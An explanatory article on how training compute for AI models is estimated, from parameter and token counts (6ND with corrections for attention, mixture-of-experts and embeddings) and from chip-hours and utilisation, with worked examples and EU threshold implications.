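# Counting training compute and effective compute for AI models, and how data quality enters the measure

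## What training compute is and why it is counted

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train an AI model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Totals for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are so large that people write them as powers of ten. Forecasters use the count to project how capable future models will be, companies use it to plan training runs, and some laws use it to decide which models they cover. The count doesn't measure how well a developer used the operations, so researchers also use effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods.

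### What happens in a training run

A language model is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. By convention, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, with each token counted every time the model trains on it. For example, a hypothetical model could have 100 billion parameters and 12 trillion training tokens. This model is dense, meaning that every parameter is used to process every token.

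Training repeats one cycle many times. In the forward pass, the computer runs a batch of text through the model, which gives a probability for every possible next token at each position. The loss measures how poorly those probabilities predicted the tokens that actually came next. In the backward pass, the computer works through the model's layers in reverse and calculates how much a slight increase in each parameter would have raised or lowered the loss. An algorithm called the optimiser then adjusts every parameter slightly to lower the loss, and the cycle repeats with the next batch.

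Nearly all of the arithmetic happens in the forward and backward passes. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, gives the backward pass about twice as many operations as the forward pass. Each layer needs two backward calculations, each roughly as large as the forward one. One finds how the loss depends on the layer's parameters. The other finds how the loss depends on the layer's inputs, and the layer before it uses that result in its own backward calculations. Updating the parameters adds little because it happens only once per batch. In all, training a dense model takes about six operations per parameter per token, which comes to 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP for the invented model.

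FLOP is an amount of computation and FLOP/s, operations per second, is a speed, so they differ in the same way as kilometres and kilometres per hour. The two are easy to confuse because many authors write "FLOPs" for the amount and "FLOPS" for the speed. *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP*, a practical guide to compute accounting, gives the example of NVIDIA's H100 chip, whose peak speed in a common 16-bit number format is 989 trillion FLOP/s, or at most 3.56 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour. At that speed, one H100 would need about 230 years to train the invented model, and 10,000 of them would need a little over eight days. Both figures are too low because real runs never sustain the peak speed.

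Most of the computation in a neural network consists of multiplying an input by a parameter and adding the result to a running total. Chips do both in a single instruction, the fused multiply-add, which some authors and some measuring software count as one operation. Epoch AI counts it as two, as do chip makers when they state peak speeds. A count that treats it as one would therefore be half as large as it should be for comparison with those speeds.

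### Loss and the scaling law

The loss on a single token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token. A model's loss on a body of text is the average over its tokens. If a model always gave the right token a probability of one quarter, its loss would be 1.39. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, or 4 in this case.

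A model's loss is hard to interpret without the text it was measured on. OpenAI recently published the loss of 13 of its models on text from its own codebase, so nobody outside the company can repeat the test. The trend is still informative because the text is the same for every model. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

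Loss also falls in a fairly regular way as models and datasets grow, and a formula that describes this is called a scaling law. The best known comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who fitted it in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). It usually carries the name of the model they built on the strength of it, Chinchilla:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the predicted loss. E is the loss that would remain at any scale, because even a perfect model cannot predict with certainty which of several sensible words a writer will pick. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. The researchers estimated the constants by training several hundred models of different sizes, and published the values E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

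For the invented model, the parameter term is 0.074 and the data term is 0.089, so the predicted loss is about 1.85. Adding parameters and data can reduce only the 0.16 that comes from these two terms. That part also falls slowly because the exponents are small. Doubling the number of tokens, for example, shrinks the data term by about 18%.

Compute depends on the product of parameters N and tokens D, so on a fixed budget a bigger model must be trained on less data. The compute-optimal split gives the lowest loss for the budget. In the formula, this is where αA/N^α = βB/D^β, so that one per cent more parameters would lower the loss by as much as one per cent more tokens. As the budget C grows, the optimal N grows in proportion to C^(β/(α+β)) and the optimal D in proportion to C^(α/(α+β)). With the published exponents these powers are 0.45 and 0.55, so N and D should grow at nearly the same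 rate.

Hoffmann and colleagues also reached that conclusion without the formula. They fixed a compute budget, trained several models that split it differently between size and data, found the size with the lowest loss, and repeated this at other budgets. The best size grew roughly as the square root of compute. In their 2020 work on scaling laws, Jared Kaplan and colleagues had instead recommended growing parameters about three times as fast as data.

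Moderate changes in the split between parameters and tokens have little effect on the predicted loss. For 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, the published formula puts the optimum at about 101 billion parameters and 11.9 trillion tokens, which almost exactly matches the invented model. A popular rule of thumb, taken from Chinchilla (70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens), is 20 tokens per parameter, which would spend the same budget on 245 billion parameters and 4.9 trillion tokens. The formula gives a loss of 1.853 for the first split and 1.859 for the second. Developers often deliberately train a smaller model on more tokens than the optimum, since it is cheaper to run afterwards.

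### Why people count it

Compute is an appealing measure largely because developers know it in advance. They choose N and D before the run starts, and small runs give them an idea of how well the large one will perform. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, as saying that labs spend so heavily on experiments first because they want to be sure of the algorithm before committing to a long pretraining run, the main phase of training on text.

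Compute also predicts ability, though only roughly. According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of models, scaling laws can predict test scores from compute within one family of models. Between families, with their different designs and data, the prediction is worse but the correlation remains. Epoch AI trusts it enough to run it backwards. When a developer discloses almost nothing, the institute fits curves of test scores against compute for models where it knows both, then reads off the compute that would match the secretive model's scores. (It warns users to leave such estimates out of any study of how compute relates to scores, since the argument would be circular.)

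Another reason to count compute is that outsiders can partly check it, because training takes chips, buildings and electricity, which leave traces. Epoch AI follows data centres through satellite images and building permits, and with *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) it began publishing estimates of the capacity that five leading developers use. These estimates don't measure a single run, because a company divides its chips between research, training and serving customers. But they do limit what a company could plausibly have done, and no comparable outside check exists for most other facts about a model.

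Loss is the obvious alternative to compute as a measure. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that labs adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool that can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit.

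The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 describes two problems with pretraining loss as a measure in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Pretraining loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for successes. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than its o3 (0.876 against 0.902), but scores lower on Anthropic's index of general capability (137 against 149). A developer could also make its loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, since customers don't pay for loss. The second problem seems to me to affect any measure that only the developer can take, though it affects a count of operations less.

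### How large the largest runs are

The largest training run known to Epoch AI is that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly seventy times the compute of the invented model. Epoch AI grades its estimates by confidence. The 90% interval is a factor of 3 either way for the highest grade, 10 for the middle one and about 31 for the lowest. Even at the highest grade, the interval for Grok 4 would run from 1.7 × 10^26 to 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

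The record may well be out of date, too. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval of four to six). Extending that trend from Grok 4 would put the largest training run in late 2026 near 5 × 10^27 FLOP.

The leading labs may not have kept to the trend. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that pushed the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP each, and in many cases far less, as 机器之心 reported. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, adds that the figure includes post-training, the work done on a model after pretraining. "Most" allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, a well-informed outsider commenting in the thread, thinks that Anthropic's biggest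 models, Mythos and Fable, probably used more. He guesses at 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP for a successor whose pretraining Anthropic has put off until January 2027. The safest reading is that the largest finished run used at least a few times 10^26 FLOP, and that only the companies know how much more.

### Equal compute, unequal models

If most of Anthropic's 2026 models really took less compute than Grok 4, then much of their capability comes from something other than compute. Two OpenAI models provide a cleaner comparison. GPT-3, from 2020, is a dense model with 175 billion parameters. The much newer gpt-oss-20b is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a small part of the network. OpenAI reports that it has 20.9 billion parameters, of which 3.6 billion are active for any one token. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, the two models used the same amount of training compute,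 but gpt-oss-20b does substantially better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects.

The Chinchilla formula gives little support to the idea that the split between size and data explains the gap between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b. GPT-3 trained on only about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. gpt-oss-20b has 49 times fewer active parameters, so the same compute covers about 49 times as many tokens. But counting only active parameters, the formula's two reducible loss terms add up to 0.312 for GPT-3 and 0.314 for gpt-oss-20b. GPT-3 is too big for its data and gpt-oss-20b is too small, and the predicted losses come out about equal. This is a rough check, because the formula was fitted to dense models and the inactive parameters surely help somewhat. Still, most of the gap must come from factors the formula treats as constant, such as network design and text quality,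 or from post-training, which it does not cover.

Some of the gap may also be specific to the test. Epoch AI's newsletter notes that developers can tune models to do well on benchmarks in ways that don't carry over to real use, and MMLU has been a standard target for years. This is a reason to think the difference is smaller than it looks, but hardly a reason to think there isn't one.

More training resources can also bring little improvement. Transformer reports that Grok 4's pretraining used more data than any model before it, yet it did not perform markedly better in assessments than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked algorithmic improvements that its competitors had.

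According to 机器之心, Kaplan concludes from Anthropic's own experience that algorithmic progress has driven most recent gains. He therefore says total training compute is now a much worse indicator of ability than pretraining loss, and that a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI development, because experiments, synthetic data (text that models generate for training) and reinforcement learning all use huge amounts of it.

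## Counting operations from the model's design

When a developer publishes a model's parameter count N and training token count D, anyone can estimate the training compute C, in FLOP, with the formula C ≈ 6ND. The formula works well for dense models trained on fairly short texts. It needs corrections for long texts and for mixture-of-experts designs, and the mixture-of-experts correction can change the estimate more than tenfold.

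### Where the six comes from

Nearly all of a language model's parameters are in matrices. A matrix that turns n input numbers into m output numbers has m × n parameters. In the forward pass, the model multiplies each parameter in the matrix by one input and adds the result to a running total, so it performs two operations per parameter for every token.

Both backward-pass calculations start from m error numbers, which give the effect of each output on the loss. Multiplying them by the same matrix gives the effect of each input. Multiplying each error number by each input and summing the results over the batch gives the effect of each parameter. Each calculation again takes two operations per parameter. *MoRE* (2026), a paper on mixture-of-experts design, uses the same split of 2 + 2 + 2.

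Summed over all the matrices, each token takes 2N operations in the forward pass and 4N in the backward pass, so D tokens take 6ND. For the invented model, with 100 billion parameters and 12 trillion tokens, this gives 6 × 10^11 × 1.2 × 10^13 = 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

The formula leaves out the optimiser's updates, which take comparatively few operations. For Beam, an open-weight model that Reflection released in November 2026, the figures in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) imply batches of about 50 million tokens. Even if each update took 20 operations for every one of Beam's parameters, the updates would add less than two parts in a million to the count. The formula also leaves out the repeated operations when developers run parts of the forward pass twice to save memory.

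### What attention adds

Attention is the step in which a token uses information from the tokens before it. For each token, the model computes a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers. It compares the token's query with the key of every earlier token and uses the results to take a weighted average of the values. The multiplications in the comparison and the average involve no parameters, so 6ND doesn't include them.

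Their size depends on the model's shape. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give the parameter count of a standard design as

N ≈ 12 × layers × width²

Width is the number of values that represent each token as it passes through the model. Each layer has four attention matrices of width × width and two larger matrices of width × 4 width, which together contain (4 + 8) × width² = 12 × width² parameters. The invented model could have 80 layers and a width of 10,240, which gives 80 × 12 × 10,240² ≈ 100.7 billion parameters.

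In each layer, comparing a query with one key takes 2 × width operations, and adding in one value takes another 2 × width. The average token has half the context before it, so the forward cost of attention is 2 × layers × context × width per token. The parameters cost 2N, or 24 × layers × width². Dividing the first by the second gives

attention ÷ parameter cost ≈ context / (12 × width)

Both operation counts are twice as large in the backward pass as in the forward pass, so their ratio is the same for training as a whole. For the invented model, the ratio works out as follows.

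| Context length (tokens) | Added by attention, earlier tokens only | Added by attention, whole grid |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 3.3% | 6.7% |
| 32,768 | 27% | 53% |
| 131,072 | 107% | 213% |
| 1,048,576 | 853% | 1,707% |

At 4,096 tokens, the correction raises the total only slightly, from 7.2 × 10^24 to 7.4 × 10^24 FLOP. At a million tokens, attention takes more than eight times as much compute as everything else. But developers usually use very long texts only for a short stage near the end of training. If only 1% of the invented model's training tokens came from million-token texts, attention in that stage would add about 8.5% to the total.

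The last column covers a different way of counting. Software can lay out the comparisons between tokens as a square grid, in which half the cells compare a token with later text that the model is supposed to predict. The model masks that half, or ignores its results. Epoch AI's formulas for individual layers count the whole grid, which doubles the attention term to context/(6 × width). Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, suspect that Hoffmann's team at DeepMind did the same. Counting half the grid is better for most language models, because they don't use the other half and efficient software skips it. *LLaDA MoE v2* (2026) rightly counts the whole grid, because LLaDA is a diffusion language model, which fills in hidden words throughout a text, so its tokens attend in both directions.

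### The European Commission's footnote

Kaplan and colleagues left attention out of their own estimates because their models' width was much larger than a twelfth of the context length. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) help developers work out their duties under the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The guidelines give the formula 6ND for large dense models, but footnote 13 mistakenly defines a model as large if its number of parameters, rather than its width, is significantly larger than a twelfth of the context length.

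Almost every language model passes the test in the footnote. With a context of 1,048,576 tokens, the threshold is about 87,000. The invented model passes because it has 100 billion parameters, more than a million times the threshold. But its width of 10,240 is far below the threshold, and 6ND would leave out about nine tenths of the operations.

In practice the mistake matters less, because so little training happens at such lengths. The guidelines also accept any method accurate to within 30%. The mistake is more likely to be a problem for small models, because they are narrow. One of the Commission's examples applies 6ND to a model with 600 million parameters. A model of that size might have 24 layers and a width of 1,440. Attention would then add 24% at a context of 4,096 tokens, which is most of the permitted error, and 47% at 8,192.

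### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain a set of alternative blocks called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The model doesn't run the other experts for that token in either pass, so N in the formula has to be the number of active parameters.

For DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, counting all parameters instead of only the active ones would give a figure 18 times too high. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and 14.8 trillion training tokens. The right count is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 671 billion parameters would give 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which is well over the EU's threshold.

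Figures from DeepSeek's engineers let us check the rule. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) report that training takes about 250 billion FLOP per token for texts of 4,096 tokens. The rule gives six times 37 billion active parameters, or 222 billion, and attention explains the gap. The paper also reports that each chip ran at 432 trillion FLOP/s counting the whole attention grid, and at 385 trillion leaving out the masked half. The masked half therefore accounts for 47 trillion FLOP/s. The other half must account for the same amount, which is 12% of the lower figure. Subtracting 12% from 250 billion leaves about 220 billion FLOP per token for the parameters, very close to the rule's 222 billion.

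The shortcut for attention, context/(12 × width), is less accurate here. DeepSeek-V3 has a width of about 7,000, so the shortcut would put attention at 5% of the operations from the parameters, when it is about 14%. The shortcut assumes that a layer's queries, keys and values are as wide as the model, but DeepSeek's figures imply that they are nearly three times the model's width. Counting attention from the actual dimensions is safer for unusual designs.

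Reflection published enough detail about Beam's design to calculate its parameter count. Each of the model's 49 mixture-of-experts layers has 256 experts and uses eight of them per token.

| Part of Beam | All parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 493.25 | 15.41 |
| Attention matrices | 5.45 | 5.45 |
| Three dense layers' feed-forward blocks | 0.94 | 0.94 |
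| Routers | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Input embedding | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Output layer | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Total | 501.3 | 23.4 |

Both totals match the published ones. Beam's pretraining on 23.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly the same as DeepSeek-V3's. Using all the parameters would give an answer 21 times too high.

Beam's design also limits the compute needed for attention. Five layers in every six attend only to the previous 512 tokens. At the 16,384-token length of its pretraining texts, attention adds at most about 5% to the compute, compared with about 22% if every layer attended to the whole text. Reflection later trained Beam on 100 billion tokens at a context length of 512,000. In that stage, attention takes more compute than all the active parameters, but the stage is so short that this adds only about half a per cent to the pretraining total.

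### Repeated text, frozen parameters and images

Developers often train on the same text several times, and each full pass through a dataset is called an epoch. A repeated token takes as much compute to process as a new one, so D has to include the repeats. Beam's 23.8 trillion training tokens came from 13.7 trillion unique ones, so counting only unique tokens would make the total 42% too low. Reflection used its code 2.3 times over on average, but its multilingual web text only 0.7 times, so some of that text was never used.

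The error can be far larger when a model trains for many epochs. One example in the European Commission's guidelines is a model with 2.6 billion parameters that trained on 61 billion tokens for 164 epochs, or about 10 trillion tokens. That comes to 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, above the 10^23 that the guidelines use as a sign of a general-purpose model. Counting only one epoch would give less than 10^21 FLOP.

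Frozen parameters are ones that a developer leaves unchanged during training, usually when adapting an existing model. Each requires fewer than six operations per token, because training skips the two operations that calculate how to adjust it. If earlier layers contain trainable parameters, training still has to carry the error back through the frozen parameter, which then requires four operations, two forward and two backward. If everything before it is frozen too, the backward pass can stop before reaching it, and it requires only the two forward operations.

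Suppose a developer freezes the whole invented model and trains small matrices added to every layer. Each token then takes about 4N operations, a third fewer than in full training. Freezing the first half of the layers and training the second half also takes about 4N, because half the parameters take two operations each per token and the other half take six.

For images, the link between parameters and operations can break down completely. A convolutional network slides the same small filters across a picture, so it uses each parameter many times. Epoch AI recommends counting connections instead, at two operations each in the forward pass. Its guide describes a layer with 16 filters of 5 × 5 × 5 numbers, or 2,000 parameters in all, which it applies at 200 × 200 positions. The forward pass takes 160 million operations per image, where the parameter rule would give 4,000. (The guide's own worked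 example arrives at about a trillion, because it squares the image's height and width by mistake.)

Operations are easier to count for image models built on the transformer, the design behind most language models. These models cut a picture into patches and treat each patch as a token, so 6ND works if D counts patches. But developers don't always publish the number of training images. For an image model with a billion parameters, the Commission used chip time instead.

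### How embedding parameters changed the scaling advice

A language model has two matrices with a row for every entry in its vocabulary. The input embedding is a table from which the model looks up the numbers for each token, which involves no arithmetic. The output layer turns the model's final numbers into a score for every possible next token by matrix multiplication, which takes the usual six operations per parameter. A careful count therefore includes the output layer and leaves out the input table. If a model uses one matrix for both jobs, that matrix is counted once.

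Published parameter counts don't follow a single convention. Beam's 23.4 billion active parameters include both the input and output embedding matrices, so leaving out the input matrix lowers its compute estimate by 3%. *LLaDA MoE v2* includes both matrices in its parameter counts but leaves both out of its operation counts. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) excludes embeddings from active parameters and adds attention separately. For a large model, these choices change the compute estimate by a few per cent.

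For small models they matter a great deal, and they helped mislead the field for two years about how large to make models. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73, while in 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found an exponent of about 0.50. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model 5.4 times bigger according to the first figure, but only 3.2 times bigger according to the second. The earlier advice influenced the size of GPT-3.

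Kaplan and colleagues left both vocabulary matrices out of N, and therefore out of 6ND. Pearce and Song (2024) show in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* why this raises the exponent. By their fit, a model with a million parameters outside the embeddings has 5.7 million in total, while one with a billion has 1.05 billion. The second model is 182 times bigger than the first, but appears 1,000 times bigger when embeddings are left out.

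If the best model size really grows as the square root of compute, moving from the smaller model to the larger one takes 182² times the compute, or about 33,000 times. Someone who leaves out embeddings sees size grow 1,000-fold and compute grow 182,000-fold, and infers an exponent of 0.57 instead of 0.5. Leaving out embeddings also changes which model appears best for each compute budget, which raises the exponent further. Pearce and Song's full calculation gives 0.74 to 0.78 over the range of sizes in the 2020 work. They also trained five tiny models as a test, and the same runs gave 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without embeddings.

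Porian and colleagues investigated the question with more than 900 training runs on models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. Leaving out the output layer understated the size of their smallest model by 94%, but that of their largest by only 8%. On one of their two datasets, copying the 2020 set-up gave an exponent of 0.84, and counting the output layer lowered it to 0.71. They then shortened the warm-up, the opening stretch of training in which the size of the parameter updates gradually rises. This lowered the exponent to 0.60, because the original warm-up had been too long for small models. Finally, tuning the optimiser separately for each model size lowered it to 0.50. Correcting the way the update size shrinks over a run, which Hoffmann and colleagues had offered as the explanation, made little difference.

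By this evidence, the counting error was the largest cause of the gap but accounts for only about two fifths of it. Pearce and Song give it a bigger role, partly because they were trying to explain the 2020 paper's figure of 0.73, which already includes an adjustment for batch size. Porian and colleagues set out to reproduce the unadjusted figure, 0.88. The Porian experiments seem the better guide to how much each cause contributed, since they changed one thing at a time in models of realistic size.

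The parameter counts behind the 2022 result are also uncertain. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) recalculated the sizes of Hoffmann's 50 models from their published dimensions and found that all of them differed from the reported figures, by 3.6% to 15.2%. The recommendation of roughly 20 tokens per parameter still held whichever counts they used.

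They also tested why some errors are harmless. If every parameter count is wrong by the same percentage, the fitted formula absorbs the error in its constant A and the exponents stay the same. Adding a fixed number of parameters to every model changes the exponents, because it changes the counts for small models by a much larger percentage than those for large ones. Leaving out embeddings distorts the counts similarly, which is why it changed the fit more than errors of 15% did.

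## Counting operations from chips and time

Anyone who knows how many chips a developer used, and for how long, can estimate training compute without knowing anything about the model. The formula is

C = number of chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the training run achieves. The invented model needs 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP. An H100 has a 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s, so at 40% utilisation it performs about 396 trillion operations a second. The run takes about 5.1 million H100-hours, or 21 days on 10,000 chips.

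Developers often publish chip-hours but not utilisation, so outsiders have to assume a value. The European Commission did so for an image model that took 200,000 chip-hours on A100s, NVIDIA's previous generation. A peak of 300 trillion FLOP/s per chip and an assumed utilisation of 50% give 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP, just above the 10^23 threshold that the Commission treats as a sign of a general-purpose model. Any utilisation below 46% would have put the model below that threshold.

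### What utilisation to assume

Chips fall short of their peak speed mostly because they have to wait for data from memory, for results from other chips, or for earlier calculations to finish. Zhao and colleagues report that each training step of DeepSeek-V3 took 19.9 seconds, and that chips spent about 2.1 of those seconds idle, waiting for the chips holding neighbouring layers to finish. Up to 20 of the processors on each chip were also moving data between chips instead of doing arithmetic.

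Epoch AI puts typical utilisation for large training runs at 30–50%. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives a wider range of 20–60%. If true utilisation is between 30% and 50%, assuming 40% makes the compute estimate at most a third too high or a fifth too low. If it is 20%, the same assumption makes the estimate twice the true figure.

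### Model utilisation and hardware utilisation

The backward pass uses the intermediate results of the forward pass, called activations. Storing them all can take more memory than the chips have, so developers often store only some and calculate the rest again during the backward pass, which is called recomputation. Recomputing everything amounts to a second forward pass, so each token takes eight operations per parameter instead of six, or 33% more.

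Those extra operations account for the difference between two measures of utilisation. Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) counts only the operations that one forward and one backward pass require, while hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU) counts every operation the chips perform, including repeats. Both measures divide the operations counted per second by the chips' peak speed.

*Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues, 2022) shows how to avoid most of the repetition by recomputing only the part of attention that uses a lot of memory but needs little arithmetic. For a model the size of GPT-3, this saved 70% of activation memory and added only 2.7% to the operations. The researchers also trained a 530-billion-parameter model on 2,240 A100 chips. The table gives their MFU figures, with HFU calculated from the extra operations in each case.

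| Method | MFU | HFU |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputing everything | 42.1% | about 56% |
| Recomputing part of attention | 54.2% | about 55% |

The chips worked about equally hard either way, but with full recomputation a quarter of their work was repetition.

MFU is the right measure for estimating training compute, because it gives the same total as counting operations from the model's design. HFU is based on all the operations the chips carried out, including recomputation, and using it instead can make the estimate a third too high. The European Commission lists recomputation among the things developers need not count, so MFU also suits its rules.

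Monitoring software often reports a third figure, GPU utilisation, which is the share of time a chip is doing anything. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) notes that this figure can stay high while MFU drops, because a chip waiting for memory still counts as busy. The Commission also calls the last term in its formula "GPU utilisation", but its guidelines don't define it.

Even MFU depends on a convention for counting attention operations. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) counts the whole attention grid, including the masked half. DeepSeek-V3's MFU is 43.7% on that basis and 38.9% if the masked half is excluded.

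### Which peak speed to use

A chip has several peak speeds, and using the wrong one can double the estimate. Chips can store numbers in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and halving the bits roughly doubles the peak speed. Some NVIDIA chips can also exploit sparsity, which means they skip half the multiplications if half the parameters are zero in a regular pattern. Data sheets often quote the resulting doubled speed, marked only by an asterisk. According to Epoch AI's guide, that speed matters only for running models, not for training them.

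Suppose a developer reports that training the invented model took 5.1 million H100-hours at 40% of the 16-bit peak. The operation count then depends on which peak speed is used, as follows.

| Peak speed used | Trillion FLOP/s | Estimated compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 989 | 7.2 × 10^24 |
| 16-bit with sparsity | about 1,980 | 1.4 × 10^25 |
| 8-bit | about 1,980 | 1.4 × 10^25 |
| 8-bit with sparsity | about 3,960 | 2.9 × 10^25 |

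Only the first is right, and each of the others would put the model over the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

The 8-bit peak can still be the right one to use, if the utilisation figure was calculated from it. Papers differ on which peak they divide by. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* uses the peak for the format in which the model trains, while *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for training and serving systems, always uses the 16-bit peak. DeepSeek's engineers also divided by the 16-bit peak, although they trained DeepSeek-V3 largely in 8-bit numbers. Their utilisation of 38.9% would be about 19% if they had divided by the 8-bit peak. Multiplying each percentage by its own peak gives the same compute, but multiplying 38.9% by the 8-bit peak would give twice as much.

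When a developer doesn't disclose the number format used in training, Epoch AI guesses it from the date and the type of developer. Few people trained models with 16-bit numbers before 2019, but large companies soon had engineers who could set up 16-bit training. For Image GPT, a 2020 OpenAI model that took about 2,500 days of V100 chip time, Epoch AI assumed the 16-bit peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s and 30% utilisation, which gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

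### Checking DeepSeek-V3 both ways

DeepSeek published enough about DeepSeek-V3 for readers to try both methods. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives 180,000 H800 chip-hours per trillion tokens, or 2.664 million for all 14.8 trillion. The H800 has the same peak 16-bit speed as the H100, so at 38.9% utilisation the chips performed 3.7 × 10^24 operations. Multiplying the reported 250 billion FLOP per token by 14.8 trillion tokens also gives 3.7 × 10^24. The shortcut 6ND gives a lower figure, 3.3 × 10^24, because it leaves out attention.

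This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because MFU is itself calculated from an operation count. DeepSeek's engineers multiplied the operations per token by the tokens processed per second, then divided by the peak speed. If their count per token had been 20% too high, the MFU would also have been 20% too high, and the two totals would still have matched. The match does confirm that the reported chip-hours fit the reported training speed of 273 billion tokens a day.

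A more independent test is to assume a typical utilisation instead of using the reported one. At 40%, the chip-hours give 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and 30% to 50% gives 2.8 × 10^24 to 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The operation count falls well inside that range.

Chip-hours also give an upper limit on training compute. Running at their full 8-bit peak, DeepSeek's chips could have performed only about 1.9 × 10^25 operations in the reported time. This rules out the estimate of 6.0 × 10^25 operations, which comes from wrongly counting all 671 billion parameters instead of only the active ones.

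### Whether an 8-bit operation should count as one

Epoch AI and the European Commission count every operation equally, whatever its number format. Epoch AI also counts integer operations for older models that were trained with them.

The main argument for equal counting is that the number format has little effect on what a model learns. According to Erben and colleagues, a model trained in 32-bit numbers performs only marginally better than one trained with as many operations in 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek compared 8-bit with 16-bit training on models of 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, and Zhao and colleagues report a relative loss of accuracy below 0.25%. DeepSeek kept some steps, such as adding up results, in higher precision. If a model learns almost as much from an 8-bit operation as from a 16-bit one, counting the 8-bit operation as half would make the total a worse guide to the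 model's ability.

The argument against counting operations equally at every precision is that low-precision operations take less time and energy. A developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit training can perform up to twice as many operations with the same chips in the same time, so the count no longer tracks spending or electricity. The gap is far larger in designs such as BitNet, which stores each parameter in a single bit and replaces most multiplications with additions. Erben and colleagues cite energy savings of 8.8 to 38.8 times for BitNet, and suggest that the formula 6ND might shrink to as little as 0.16ND. That would lower the count for the invented model from 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP to 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

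The 0.16 weights operations by energy rather than counting them. Erben and colleagues got it by dividing six by the ratio of energy per operation. Multiplications make up half of the six, so if BitNet removed all of them and kept every addition, a plain count would still be about 3ND. For predicting ability, counting operations equally at every precision seems well supported down to 8 bits. For estimating cost, chip-hours are a better measure than any count of operations.

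### How closely the two methods agree

Neither method measures operations directly. Software tools called profilers are meant to, but Epoch AI found that most of them gave wrong totals once the count included the backward pass.

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models from Epoch AI's database. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68, so a twofold gap is not unusual. One set of estimates accounts for about 90% of the variation in the other (R² = 0.897), but this overstates how closely the methods agree, because R² is high whenever the models differ in size much more than the methods differ from each other. In an earlier comparison of a few models, Epoch AI found no gap larger than a factor of 1.7.

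Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both estimates and that regulators use the geometric mean, the square root of their product, which differs from each estimate by the same factor. If one estimate is 1.4 times the other, the mean is 18% above the lower one. If the true value equals that mean, both estimates are within the 30% error that the Commission allows. With a twofold gap, the true value would be 41% above the lower estimate, which exceeds that limit.

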